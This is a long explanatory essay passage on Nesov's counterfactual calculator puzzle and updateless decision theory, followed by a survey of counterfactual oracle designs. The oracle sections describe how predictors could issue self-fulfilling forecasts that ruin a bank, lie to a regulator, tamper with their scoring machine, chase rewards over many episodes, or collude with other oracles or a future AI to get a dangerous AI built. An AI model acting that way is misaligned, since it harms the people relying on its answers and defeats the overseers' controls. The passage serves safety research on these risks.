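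Still, even a one-in-a-million chance that Omega uses simulations is enough to break the tie for a CDT agent. If the probability is s, answering "odd" is better by s × 0.49 and has no downside. In counterfactual mugging, where $100 is at stake against $10,000, the agent should pay by the same reasoning only if s is above 1%.

### The verdicts compared

With a prior of 50% and Nesov's rule for asking, each of these theories either recommends "odd" or ranks "odd" and "even" equally, depending on the premise in the middle column.

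| Theory | Premise that drives the verdict | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| CDT or EDT, caring only about the actual sheet | The instruction makes no difference to that sheet | Either |
| CDT, caring about all branches, with no simulation | The instruction has no causal effect in other branches | Either |
| EDT, caring about all branches, Even at 0.99 | The agent's reading is evidence about Q | Either (0.99 each) |
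| EDT, caring about all branches, Even at 0.5 | Somebody reads "even" whatever the parity of Q | "Odd" (0.99 to 0.50) |
| Timeless decision theory | The agent controls Omega's prediction but updates on "even" | Either |
| Functional decision theory, read literally | The agent controls Omega's prediction and doesn't update on "even" | "Odd" |
| Resolute choice | The agent keeps to the plan that was best before the reading, if it had one | "Odd" |
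| Cohesive decision theory | Initial credences pick the strategy | "Odd" |
| CDT, with a chance of being Omega's simulation | The instruction matters only where the real display reads "odd" | "Odd" (0.495 to 0.005) |
| UDT | The prior scores whole policies | "Odd" (0.99 to 0.50) |

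## Whether a proof does better than a calculator

All of these verdicts assume that the agent got "even" from a calculator. An agent that had worked out Q line by line might expect to be able to rely more on its answer in other worlds. One reader joked that they would reply to Omega by working out the answer with pen and paper. Nesov had posed the problem partly to ask whether knowledge gained by reasoning applies in a counterfactual when knowledge gained by observation doesn't, and he came to suspect that both have the same limits.

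### The brain as one more calculator

McAllister proposed the coin in the sealed box to find out whether the mathematics mattered. It doesn't matter for the instruction, since an agent whose scanner reads "heads" should have Omega write "tails".

Nesov said he used a formula because people normally take mathematical knowledge to hold in every situation they reason about, and he wanted to see whether having a proof would help. McAllister replied that one could run the same test with a coin and two scanners, one more reliable than the other. He found it more illuminating to treat the parity of Q as a physical fact about what certain mechanisms would do in certain circumstances.

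McAllister thinks everything worth calling knowledge resembles a calculator reading. Suppose the test asked whether 2 + 2 is even. Someone might picture two pairs of dots and match them up, or check that each line of a proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic follows from the last. Either way they rely on their brain, which is an imperfect calculator. If the counterpart's brain had given a different answer, McAllister would want the counterpart's sheet to match that answer. Another commenter imagined Omega reporting an alternate reality in which you believe that 2 + 2 = 3 as firmly as you now believe that it is 4. The commenter gave the same advice as for the calculator, which was to ask Omega what rules it is playing by.

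Nesov only partly agreed. An agent that wants to know how often its calculator or brain fails has to use some method of reasoning to find out. It can examine that method too, but only by using another. At some level it just carries out the method, and Nesov thought logic belongs at that level. He admitted he couldn't see how to reconcile the two views.

McAllister had noticed the same thing in updateless agents. Such an agent assigns a probability to "Q is even" but none to "I have calculated the expected utility of this policy correctly". It works out the scores and acts on the higher one. Its programmers may worry that it has miscalculated, but the agent could allow for that possibility only by running another calculation, which it would also have to accept without question.

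These positions are compatible, and together they put a finished proof in the same class as a calculator's display. While the agent is taking a step in a proof, it doesn't assign a probability to that step. Once the proof is finished, the agent can ask how often proofs like it contain mistakes and get a reliability figure, like the calculator's 99% but higher.

### A trillion to one against an old calculator

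In Counterfactual Proof, a variant Nesov suggested, the agent determines whether Q is even or odd by a method that is wrong once in a trillion times, and gets Even. In the counterfactual, it has only an old calculator that is wrong once in ten times, and the display reads "odd". The agent must again tell Omega what to write in the counterfactual.

Under the prior, the worlds in which the old calculator reads "odd" have these weights:

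Odd, with the calculator right: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45

Even, with the calculator wrong: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

So "odd" is the correct answer with probability 0.9 and "even" with probability 0.1, and UDT recommends "odd". The calculation doesn't use the one-in-a-trillion figure. Nesov drew this conclusion himself and added that even logical knowledge seems to apply only to the event that produced it.

Someone who counted both results as evidence about Q would reach a very different conclusion. The proof multiplies the odds of Even by about 10¹², and the "odd" reading divides them by 9. That leaves odds of about 1.1 × 10¹¹ to 1 in favour of Even.

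This conflict is sharper than the one in the original problem, where pooling the two readings gave 50%, so the agent could follow UDT without giving up anything by its own estimate. In Counterfactual Proof, the agent is almost certain that Q is Even. If it is, every sheet that the agent's instruction reaches belongs to a counterpart whose calculator gave the wrong answer. Saying "odd" leaves all those sheets wrong, in exchange for a benefit that the agent thinks has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing.

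Part of the appeal of "even" here comes from a sensible policy that Nesov's rules don't offer, which is to let whoever has the better method correct whoever has the worse one. Suppose that in each calculator world Omega worked out which parity the reliable method would in fact have given, and then wrote what the agent would dictate after getting that result. An agent that always dictated its own result would be right in all but a trillionth of cases, while deferring to the old calculator would be right in 90%. But this Omega has to run the reliable method, or do something equivalent, so it brings new information about Q into the calculator world. Nesov's Omega only works out what the agent would say *if* it had got Even. It can do that whatever the parity of Q, so the proof brings no new information about Q into the calculator world.

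The order in which the agent learns things also matters. By the earlier rule, "even" is the better instruction whenever the prior probability of Even exceeds the reliability of the counterpart's calculator, which is now 90%. Suppose that before the two situations diverged, a friend with a good feel for such formulas had persuaded the agent that Even was 95% likely. The weights become 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 for Even and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 for Odd, so the agent should say "even". The friend's hunch changes the instruction because the counterpart heard it too, while a proof that is wrong once in a trillion times does not, because the counterpart never saw it.

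### The theorem prover that hasn't finished

A participant called Perplexed replaced the calculator with an automatic theorem prover. In the actual world the program has finished and reports that Q is even, but in the counterfactual it still shows "Working". Nesov said he would be indifferent to what Omega writes in the counterfactual.

If the program is equally likely to be still running whatever the parity of Q, its message carries no information. Let u be the chance that it hasn't finished. Even and Odd then each have a weight of 0.5 × u, and neither instruction is better than the other. (Real provers may not be so even-handed. If this one finished in time for 80% of Even formulas and 60% of Odd ones, "Working" would have a weight of 0.1 for Even and 0.2 for Odd, and the agent should say "odd".)

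| The agent's evidence | The counterpart's display | Judged by the prior | Counting both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reading of "even", 99% reliable | "odd", 99% reliable | "Odd", 99 to 1 | Tie |
| A result of Even, wrong once in a trillion times | "odd", 90% reliable | "Odd", 9 to 1 | "Even", about 10¹¹ to 1 |
| A finished proof of Even | "Working" | Tie | "Even", by as much as the agent trusts the proof |

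In some ways the last case is the hardest to accept. With the calculators, the agent could think of "odd" as deference to somebody with their own evidence. Here the counterpart has no evidence and would presumably welcome a hint, yet the agent has no reason to give one hint over the other, despite having a proof. But since the two answers tie, the agent can say "even" because of the proof and still follow an optimal policy. Anyone who finds indifference absurd can therefore let the proof break ties without departing from UDT. This isn't possible in Counterfactual Proof, because "even" has the lower score there.

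### The impossible half of the sum

All the updateless scores depend on summing over worlds where Q is Even and worlds where Q is Odd. But Q has only one parity, so half the weight in the sum belongs to impossible worlds. The objection is weaker with the coin in the box, because a coin that landed heads might have landed tails.

In the Substack post *Against Possible Worlds*, apeinthecoat102771 uses a problem of this kind to argue against the whole framework of possible worlds. The example is the 121,735,329th digit of pi. Without special knowledge of that digit, the probability that it is odd seems to be 1/2. But if a probability is a share of possible worlds, it's unclear how anyone could justify the 1/2, since the digit is the same in every possible world.

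One participant in the forum discussion argued more narrowly that an agent can suppose an *observation* had been different, but can't directly suppose a necessary fact had been different. Nesov disagreed, saying that Omega could offer the agent control over the worlds where Q is actually Odd. The participant wanted to answer that Omega couldn't do this if Q is Even. Nesov replied that the offer is a promise about all the possible worlds that fit a description, and if no world fits, Omega keeps its promise by doing nothing.

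This seems right, and it answers part of the objection. An agent that is 99% sure of Even should still say "odd" to Nesov's offer, since that is correct if any of the worlds in the offer exist and harmless if none do. So an agent can sensibly give instructions for a situation that it thinks is probably impossible. But the original problem, unlike Nesov's offer, requires the agent to weigh worlds of both parities, because a display of "odd" is compatible with either. The objector can still ask why the agent should give a weight of 0.495 to worlds that it now thinks almost certainly can't exist.

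The usual philosophical treatment of counterfactuals doesn't help an agent choose an instruction, because it makes every counterfactual with an impossible antecedent true. Williamson, in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, uses the example of whales, which are mammals by nature and presumably couldn't have been fish. On the orthodox semantics, "If whales were fish, their behaviour would differ from what it actually is" is true, and so is the claim that their behaviour would be just as it actually is. Likewise, if Q is Even, then "If Q were Odd, 'odd' would be the correct answer" and "If Q were Odd, 'even' would be the correct answer" are both true.

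Some philosophers therefore accept impossible worlds alongside possible ones, noting that people often reason carefully about theories they think can't be true without concluding that everything follows from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* distinguishes several kinds. Some worlds break the laws of classical logic, and only some of those contain true contradictions. A world where an Even Q is Odd looks milder than either, because it doesn't openly violate any law of logic. But the parity of Q follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone there who evaluated the whole formula would reach a contradiction. The world seems coherent only to a reasoner who doesn't get that far, such as Nesov's agent, which can't evaluate the formula.

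Nesov held a similar view of possible worlds. In his reading of UDT, they correspond to the histories that, as far as the agent can tell, programs might produce. He remarked that some of these histories easily indicate that 2 + 2 = 5. He answered the objection by saying that anyone who makes decisions has to consider impossible options anyway.

Suppose an agent's program fully determines what it does, and will make it take the $10 when it is offered a choice of $5 or $10. Then "the agent takes the $5" is mathematically false, just like "Q is Odd" when Q is Even. But the agent can't choose sensibly without considering what would happen if it took the $5.

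Careless handling of this impossibility leads to what decision theorists call the five-and-ten problem. Suppose an agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I do X, my utility is y", then does the X with the highest y. It might reason that $10 is worth more than $5, so it will never take the $5. But a false statement implies anything, so the agent can derive a utility of a million from "I take the $5", and it takes the $5.

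One proposed remedy was to prefer short proofs. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant conjectured informally that if an impossible supposition leads to some result by a short proof, and to the opposite result only by much longer ones, then the first result is what would have happened. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* describes an agent that takes action 1 if its search for a certain proof succeeds. The search fails, so the agent takes action 2. But if the agent's formal theory were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the search would succeed and the agent would take action 1 and receive a utility of 0. The conjecture therefore implies that the agent would have received 0 if it had taken action 1. But this 0 comes from a world where the agent's theory is inconsistent, which isn't the world we want to know about when we ask how a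 different choice would have turned out.

So Nesov is right that deciders can't avoid impossible suppositions, and that this difficulty isn't unique to his problem. But his reply is incomplete as a defence of the 0.495. An agent has to leave its own choice open while it is choosing, since otherwise there would be nothing to decide. It doesn't have to leave the parity of Q open in the same way, and after a proof that fails once in a trillion times, it has every ordinary reason to treat the parity as settled. The parity stays open because the agent decides to judge by the prior, and that decision needs a separate defence.

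A proof would differ from a calculator only if the method of proof could never go wrong. If Q is Odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would say after establishing that Q is Even. With a calculator, Omega can imagine the wrong word on the display, and with Nesov's reliable method, it can imagine the one error in a trillion. But if the method were infallible, nothing could lead an agent to prove that an Odd number is Even, so Omega would have nothing to predict. If Omega then left the counterpart's sheet alone, the agent's instruction would take effect only where Q is Even, and the agent should say "even". If Omega instead looked up how the agent's program responds to the input "I have proved Even", whether or not anything could produce that input, "odd" would again be the better answer. No human proof is infallible, so this exception is mainly of theoretical interest.

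### A prior for mathematics

To treat mathematical facts like coin flips, UDT needs probabilities for statements the agent hasn't settled and a point at which the agent stops ignoring what it has since proved.

The 50% for Q has to fit with the other probabilities a sensible reasoner gives to mathematical statements. One commenter imagined a second formula, R, about as complicated as Q, with the two drawn from a class of pairs whose values agree 90% of the time. Somebody who learns that R is Odd should think Q is probably Odd too. Neither formula causes the other, so Pearl's method of cutting the arrows that lead into a variable doesn't determine what the agent should hold fixed when it imagines a different R. Nesov thought two mathematical facts should count as independent when you can't infer anything about either from the other, but he called even this shaky in a puzzle where logical knowledge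 is in question.

Ordinary probability theory gives little guidance here, because it assumes a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Such a reasoner would give Even a probability of 1 or 0 from the start. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm for reasoners that need time to think. It works like a market in which every mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The price of the share is the algorithm's current probability for the statement. A separate process keeps proving theorems. The prices count as reasonable if no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

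This standard rules out many foolish beliefs. If the price of "this digit is odd" stayed at 30% for one distant digit of pi after another, a trader could buy shares in every such statement and get rich as the digits were calculated. The prices must therefore settle near 50% if no feasible strategy can predict the digits better than guessing. Once the algorithm has had time to calculate a digit, the price of the statement about it moves towards 0% or 100%. The algorithm can also detect a pattern and price its instances correctly well before anyone proves them individually. It is far too slow to use in practice, but it gives a precise meaning to the claim that Even has a probability of 50% for an agent that can't evaluate Q.

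But the prices change each day, so Q has one probability after a day of thinking and another after a thousand days. An updateless agent has to choose which day's probability to use.

### When to stop ignoring a proof

The choice of day has obvious consequences in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. An odd digit takes the place of tails, and the stakes are unchanged. Omega says that the 121,735,329th digit has turned out to be odd, and asks for $100. If the agent starts from a probability q that the digit is even, paying is worth

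q × $10,000 − (1 − q) × $100,

which is positive as long as q is above about 1%. An agent that judges by what it thought before it calculated the digit will pay. One that judges by what it thought afterwards will refuse, because there was never any possibility of a prize.

Suppose Omega asks about the first decimal digit of pi, which is 1. Hardly anyone would hand over $100 on the grounds that the digit might have been even. Yet to a reasoner that had done no mathematics, the first digit would be as uncertain as the 121,735,329th. Such a reasoner also couldn't multiply 0.5 by $10,000, so it couldn't score policies. Every updateless agent therefore has to rely on some mathematics while treating other mathematics as uncertain.

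The calculator problem has a fairly natural cutoff for what the agent can use in its answer. The agent and its counterpart have the same history until the display lights up, so the agent can use whatever both had worked out by then. If the formula for Q ended in "× 2", both could have noticed, and the agent should tell Omega to write "even" regardless of what either calculator displayed. In Counterfactual Proof, the cutoff falls after the friend's hunch and before the proof.

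A world where the coin landed heads can share its entire past with the actual world until the toss. The mugging with a digit of pi has no such point of divergence, because a world where the digit is even has always differed from ours. The agent can only go back to a time when it didn't know the digit, and how far back it should go depends on which of its former selves it chooses to trust.

Garrabrant tried to build a decision theory on logical induction, and *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) describes two problems he met. The first is that an agent never observes the results of actions it doesn't take. If the market's prices imply that taking the $10 would be a disaster, the agent takes the $5 and never sees a result that would correct the mistake. The second is that nobody knew how to make the agent updateless about its own calculations. In ordinary probability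 theory, the prior and the evidence are separate, so an agent can keep the prior and choose a response to each possible piece of evidence. A logical inductor learns by running for longer. Its early prices are the closest thing it has to a prior, but it sets them before it has learned much about anything, including the effects of the policies it has to compare.

Abram Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) offered a workaround. The agent runs the inductor for a short time and uses the resulting prices to choose a policy for acting on the conclusions of a much longer run. It then does the longer run and follows the policy. In the mugging, the short run is too brief to calculate the digit, so the agent chooses to pay. With the calculator, a short run that leaves Q at 50% leads it to instruct "odd". Demski didn't regard this as a real solution. Someone still has to choose the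 length of the short run. If it is too long, the agent already knows the digit and refuses to pay, but if it is too short, a reasoner that knows almost nothing chooses a policy that a better-informed one has to follow.

In *Updatelessness Doesn't Solve Most Problems* (2024), whose title answers Demski's, Martín Soto argued that the difficulty is a general trade-off. An agent benefits from ignoring information when somebody else's behaviour depends on a prediction of how it would use that information, as in the mugging, but loses when the information would only have helped it choose better. Early on, it can't reliably tell which kind of case it will face, because finding out requires the thinking it has postponed. Soto also didn't expect updatelessness to make bargaining safe. Two agents that commit early, each expecting on the basis of its prior that the other will give way, can end up in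 a conflict that both would have avoided by learning more first.

The trade-off also weakens the case for "odd" in Counterfactual Proof. The updateless score of 0.9 against 0.1 is correct for an agent that has decided to judge by the shared 50%. But an agent that learns of Omega's offer only after completing the proof never made that decision, and as it now sees things, the information would simply have helped. In the original problem, it could go along with the prior without losing anything. In Counterfactual Proof, it has to believe strongly enough in judging from the point where the two histories split to override odds of a hundred billion to one.

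## Question-answering machines scored only when their answer is hidden

Nesov's agent has to choose an answer for worlds where anything its counterpart writes is blocked. Some AI researchers have proposed a similar setup for oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. These oracles would answer every question as if nobody were going to read the answer.

An oracle can do harm because people act on its answers. If it is rewarded for accurate predictions, it may earn more by giving an answer that makes the world easier to predict. In 2017 Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed the counterfactual oracle, which can earn a reward only when nobody sees its answer.

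### How the reward works

Each question starts a new episode, the period over which the oracle earns its reward:

1. Somebody asks a question, and the oracle puts its answer in a sealed store.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the answer from everyone. This event is called an erasure, and it has a small probability ε, say 1%.
3. After an erasure, people wait until the truth is known. An automatic system then compares the answer with the truth and gives the oracle a score.
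4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets zero and the episode ends. Only then do people read the answer, and they can use it however they like.

Let R be the score that the automatic system would give an answer, and let I be 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't. The oracle's reward is

R′ = I × R,

and the expected reward for any answer is

ε × (expected R, given erasure) + (1 − ε) × 0.

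The oracle can't influence the random device, so ε is the same for every answer, and the best answer is the one with the highest expected score given erasure. Readers can act on the answer only in the case covered by the second term, which is always zero, so persuading them to give the oracle control of a bank wouldn't raise its score.

For a forecast of whether some event will happen, a suitable score is 1 minus the squared error. If the event has probability q and the oracle announces p, the expected score is

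1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²,

which is highest when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. Here q is the probability of the event in a world where nobody reads the forecast, so that is what the oracle announces.

### A forecast that breaks a bank

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month if nobody publishes a forecast. Depositors ignore any forecast below 30%, which leaves the chance at 5%. If the forecast is 30% or more, they withdraw their money, and the bank's chance of failing rises to 99%.

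This gives an ordinary predictor, whose forecasts are always published and scored, two self-confirming predictions, meaning forecasts that are accurate once people have read them. One is 5% and the other is 99%. Their expected scores are

5%: 1 − 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.9525

99%: 1 − 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.9901.

A predictor that maximises its score and allows for its own influence will announce a 99% chance that the bank will fail, and the announcement will ruin the bank. The predictor does this because a near-certain failure is easier to predict than a probable survival.

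Not every predictor would do this. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that a system that just reports the probabilities it believes has no preference between two self-confirming answers. They think training might produce such a system, since maximising a score takes an extra calculation that makes no difference on the training data. But the system would still need some way to choose between 5% and 99%, and nobody has specified one.

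The counterfactual oracle has only one best answer. If its answer is erased, nobody reads the forecast and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. With the probability of erasure, ε, at 1%, announcing 5% has an expected reward of 0.01 × 0.9525, or about 0.0095, while announcing 99% has one of 0.01 × (0.9525 − 0.94²), or about 0.0007. The oracle therefore announces 5%, depositors stay calm, and the forecast is also accurate when people read it.

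### A forecast that empties a road

That last step doesn't always work. Suppose a road has a 90% chance of a traffic jam if nobody publishes a forecast. If drivers read a forecast of 50% or more, enough of them take another route to cut the chance to 10%. A lower forecast leaves it at 90%.

| Forecast | Chance of a jam if drivers read it | Expected score if they read it | Expected score if nobody does |
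|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.27 | 0.91 |

The counterfactual oracle gives an answer of 90%, which is correct for the world in which nobody reads it. The drivers do read it and stay away, so the road is probably clear.

An ordinary predictor has trouble here too, because no forecast is self-confirming. It scores best by forecasting 50%, although the chance of a jam is then 10%. So a proper scoring rule can reward a forecast that is wrong by the predictor's own calculations, if the forecast affects the outcome.

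The problem arises partly from the sudden change at 50%. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, recalls that Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, addressed this problem in 1954. They used a fixed-point theorem to show that a correct public prediction can exist. If drivers reacted gradually, so that a forecast of p led to a jam with probability 0.9 − 0.8p, announcing 50% would make the chance 50%, but the counterfactual oracle would still announce 90%.

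The 90% is useful to a planner who wants to know whether the town needs a bypass, and to a driver who keeps it private, since one car makes little difference. But it's a bad thing to broadcast on the radio. Heitzig objects that people who ask an oracle a question know they will read the answer, so an answer that assumes they won't "describes the wrong world". This seems right whenever the readers' reaction is a large part of what they want to know. They can still use the oracle if they understand what it is forecasting, but they have to work out the effect of the announcement themselves.

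Armstrong found a similar pattern in a simulation. A program repeatedly predicted a number between −5 and 5, and the actual number depended partly on the prediction. One version ignored its own influence and predicted the average of the numbers it had seen. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs it settled on 4, a self-confirming prediction with a mean squared error of 16, and in the rest it got stuck at −5. A second version tried 101 possible predictions, found one that Armstrong had included to represent hacking the system, and then made that prediction every time. The counterfactual version learned only from the tenth of rounds in which its prediction was erased and replaced with 0. It settled on 1, the correct average for those rounds. By Armstrong's formula, a published prediction of 1 would have led to an average of 2.

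### Comparison with Nesov's problem

The counterpart in Nesov's problem is like an oracle after an erasure in that nobody uses what it writes. But Omega carries the agent's instruction into the counterpart's world, whereas the oracle's answer affects nothing in the world it describes except its own score.

Nesov's agent answers after its reading, but the oracle answers before the random draw, when an erasure is still possible. The erased and unerased worlds have the same history up to the draw, and the oracle can use everything it knows about that history, so it never has to choose between its evidence and its prior as the agent does. An isolated oracle would give the same answer whether it followed UDT or updated in the ordinary way.

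However, if the oracle learned in advance that people would read its answer and updated on this, it would expect zero reward for every answer and have no reason to give a good one. Under some theories, Nesov's agent should be indifferent in the same way. An updateless oracle would still answer for the world where its answer is hidden. Designers who aren't sure which kind they have built should make sure the oracle can't predict the draw.

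### Erasure as a way of choosing training data

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* gives the design a more practical interpretation. In supervised learning, a system learns to match correct answers, called labels. Dai interprets an erasure as the random selection of an episode for training. In a training episode, a simple program measures the distance between the oracle's answer and the label, which must come from a process that the answer can't affect. In the other episodes, people read the answer and the oracle learns nothing.

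An oracle trained only on old records may do badly later, because the world changes and the records may contain coincidences that don't last. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, proposes labelling a random subset of the cases the oracle meets in use, chosen only after it has answered. If the oracle can't predict which cases will be chosen, its behaviour on them is a fair sample of its behaviour on the rest.

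At a 1% erasure rate, an oracle that answers 10,000 questions learns from only about 100 of them, and people can't see those answers until they no longer need them.

Dai didn't accept that the design was safe as it stood. The oracle might predict that a hostile government or AI will one day control its training signal, and give answers that suit that future controller. In trying to approximate human behaviour, it might in effect run something like a human with different values. Training might also produce a system that does well in every episode while pursuing some other goal, which is called inner misalignment.

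In the comments, Alex Turner raised the more basic objection that the scoring program is a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so a capable enough oracle might tamper with it. Dai replied that a stored answer and a simple distance calculation offer far fewer openings than a human reader does. That is a good reason to prefer this design to one that rewards the oracle for its effect on people, but it doesn't show that the remaining risk is small. Dai came to think that the designers would need "a rather unnatural kind of agent", one that ignores its influence on the label even when it has some.

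### Asking again after an erasure

The derivation of the best answer assumed that nobody reads a forecast after an erasure. But people who ask a question want an answer, so if the device hides it, they have an obvious reason to ask again.

Suppose the traffic office may ask a second time after an erasure but never a third. The second answer earns a score only if the device hides it too. Nobody has then read anything, so the oracle announces 90%. The first answer earns a score whenever the device hides it, but in 99% of those cases the drivers go on to read the second answer. The chance of a jam given the first erasure is therefore

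0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.108.

So the first answer is now about 11%. Drivers nearly always see it, and it leads them into a jam. Allowing the question to be asked again has lowered the forecast from 90% to 11%, though nothing about the road has changed.

The bank survives one repeat, since both answers are 5%. But if the office can keep asking until an answer gets through, somebody always reads a forecast eventually, and an oracle that announces 99% every time will be right because its forecast again confirms itself.

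The simplest remedy is to forbid people to repeat a question. Rubi and Johannes doubt that people will obey, because they can rephrase a question or split it into parts, and then the training signal comes from a world that the oracle has influenced. Another proposal is to score an answer only if the device has hidden every answer to that question. If someone asks three times and each answer has a 1% chance of being hidden, that happens one time in a million. Armstrong preferred to discourage repeats, partly because under the second proposal the oracle would base all its answers on a world where somebody had asked repeatedly and got no answer, and such people may behave strangely.

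### Oracles that read one another

Two companies could each build a counterfactual oracle and ask it about the same bank. If their random devices work independently, then when one company hides its forecast, depositors usually still read the other's. Suppose any published forecast of 30% or more starts a run. If one oracle announces a high figure, the chance of failure when the other's answer is hidden is

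0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.9806.

The other oracle's best answer is then about 98%, and so is the first's. Each correctly forecasts a world without its own answer, and their answers together cause the run. Both announcing 5% is also stable, so the pair has two possible outcomes, much as the ordinary predictor did.

Rubi and Johannes illustrate this problem with an example of two AI companies forecasting semiconductor prices. They conclude that the oracles would have to forecast a world where oracles don't and can't exist, and nobody knows how to train for that, because there are no labels from such a world. Supposing that one particular oracle is missing isn't enough, since people who want an answer would build another. They also suggest a milder supposition, in which a simple program with fixed probabilities replaces the oracle.

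A commenter on Dai's post mentioned using a shared random draw to hide all the forecasts at once. Both oracles would then learn from months when depositors read no forecasts, and both would announce 5%. This would work for companies that agreed to it, but a single outsider publishing forecasts on its own schedule could bring the problem back.

### Caring about more than one question

The reward formula covers one episode, but an oracle that optimised its total score over many episodes could use its answers to influence later questions. According to Rubi and Johannes, one that maximised its total accuracy would do best with a rapid stream of easy questions, and one that minimised its total error might do best if people stopped asking. Erasure doesn't prevent this, because people read most of the answers and may change what they ask next.

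Armstrong replied that the designers choose the reward and can restrict it to a single episode. This determines what the oracle is rewarded for, but not what it ends up pursuing. A commenter on Dai's post imagined a training method that leaves the system alone after a success and scrambles it after a failure. Each decision depends on only one episode, but the systems that last are those that arrange to succeed in future episodes. Common methods instead adjust the system to reduce its error on the current example, and the commenter later agreed that the argument doesn't apply to them. Rubi and Johannes think that an oracle trained in the usual way may well care only about the current question, but they know of no way to guarantee it.

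### Bargains between oracles

The most serious difficulty involves the kind of reasoning that favoured "odd" in Nesov's problem. In *Breaking Oracles*, Armstrong argues that two oracles using UDT-style reasoning could defeat the design by cooperating. Each earns its reward only when its own answer is hidden, and people are usually reading the other's answer then. So each could publish a message that leads people to build a dangerous AI, which would then ensure that the *other* oracle gets the maximum reward.

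An honest traffic forecast has an expected score of 0.91 given erasure. Suppose an oracle in the bargain always scores 1 if people read the other's message, and 0 if the device hides both. If the device hides each message independently with a 1% chance, the bargain has an expected score of 0.99 given erasure. Each oracle gives up no reward, because its own message takes effect only when it can't earn one.

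If the oracles reason alike, they can coordinate without communicating, because each can treat its own decision as settling the other's, like the identical prisoners who cooperate. In Nesov's problem, it seemed a virtue of UDT that an agent could improve the result in a world where its own writing is blocked, but here the block is meant to prevent that.

A CDT oracle takes the other oracle's message as given, so its own message can't improve its score and it has no reason to join the bargain. Armstrong later pointed out that this isn't enough if the other oracle can first commit to a message that depends on what it predicts the CDT oracle will do, because complying then causes the reward. Armstrong proposed that the oracle suppose every copy or prediction of it gives some harmless default answer, work out how everyone else would behave, and then choose its own best answer with that behaviour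 held fixed. Such an oracle can't make the bargain, but Armstrong warned that this method would be a poor decision theory for anything else, and that an agent using it would want to replace it.

A commenter on *Breaking Oracles* suggested a similar approach, in which the oracle imagines that its own algorithm returns nothing wherever anyone runs it. The commenter compared this to simulating a world in which every calculation of the millionth digit of pi gives 7. This approach again requires the missing theory of what else would change if a mathematical fact were different.

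Even a lone oracle might make a bargain with an AI that doesn't exist yet. After an erasure, such an AI could reward the oracle for having written a message that would have brought the AI into existence sooner if someone had read it. Dai noticed that the AI would have to be an agent that pays in counterfactual mugging, because it didn't benefit from the hidden message. Armstrong listed several precautions, including short forecasts that leave a future AI no time to deliver the reward, but no clean solution. He also stressed that oracles won't automatically make these bargains, and that whether they do depends on their decision theory, their incentives and the precautions around them.

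### Scoring forecasts that change the outcome

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for forecasting that affects what it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes forecasts have no such effect. It extends the rules to conditional forecasts, which give a separate prediction for each action somebody might take. The score depends on the whole forecast, the action taken and the outcome. For the road, an honest conditional forecast would be "10% if drivers are warned, 90% if they aren't", which is more useful than either number alone.

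The forecaster may still be able to influence which action people take. Suppose a regulator can lend money to a failing bank. The bank has a 20% chance of failing with the loan and a 99% chance without it. If the forecaster is honest, the regulator lends and the forecaster's expected score is 0.84. If the forecaster falsely claims that the bank is certain to fail even with the loan, it persuades the regulator not to lend, so the claim is never tested. The forecaster is scored only on its accurate forecast of what happens without the loan, and its expected score rises to 0.9901.

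*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) describes earlier results on this problem. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that a decision maker can't use such forecasts to take the best action every time. Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision maker can get accurate forecasts by choosing at random, as long as every action has some chance of being chosen. The regulator would then sometimes lend against the advice. That would expose the lie, but the regulator would occasionally do the wrong thing on purpose. Erasure is a random choice of this kind between publishing the answer and hiding it, and the machine is scored only when its answer is hidden.

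*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes having two forecasters compete in a zero-sum game instead. For example, each one's reward could be its own score minus its rival's. If one tells the lie about the loan, its rival is honest, and the lie succeeds, both have correctly forecast 99% for the bank without a loan, so the liar gains nothing. If the regulator lends anyway, the liar's expected score is 0.2 and the rival's is 0.84. A forecaster no longer benefits from making the world more predictable, because that helps both equally. Since their rewards are exactly opposed, the two also have no reason to collude unless somebody outside the game can reward them both.

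### Forecasts for people who will read them

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI programme aims to build a predictor with no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking it counterfactual questions, such as how likely an event would be if people immediately deleted the answer. A second copy would then judge whether it was safe to reveal the answer. The paper warns that if the supposition contradicts the training data, any probability could look valid. Armstrong and O'Rorke's design avoids this problem because erasures really happen.

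A year later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from the same programme, also covered forecasts that people do read. Its predictor treats the publication of its answer as an intervention and estimates what would follow. Training uses a fixed body of data and never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. If several self-confirming forecasts exist, separate software chooses among them by written rules that people can audit. If none exists, the software can choose the forecast that comes closest to confirming itself.

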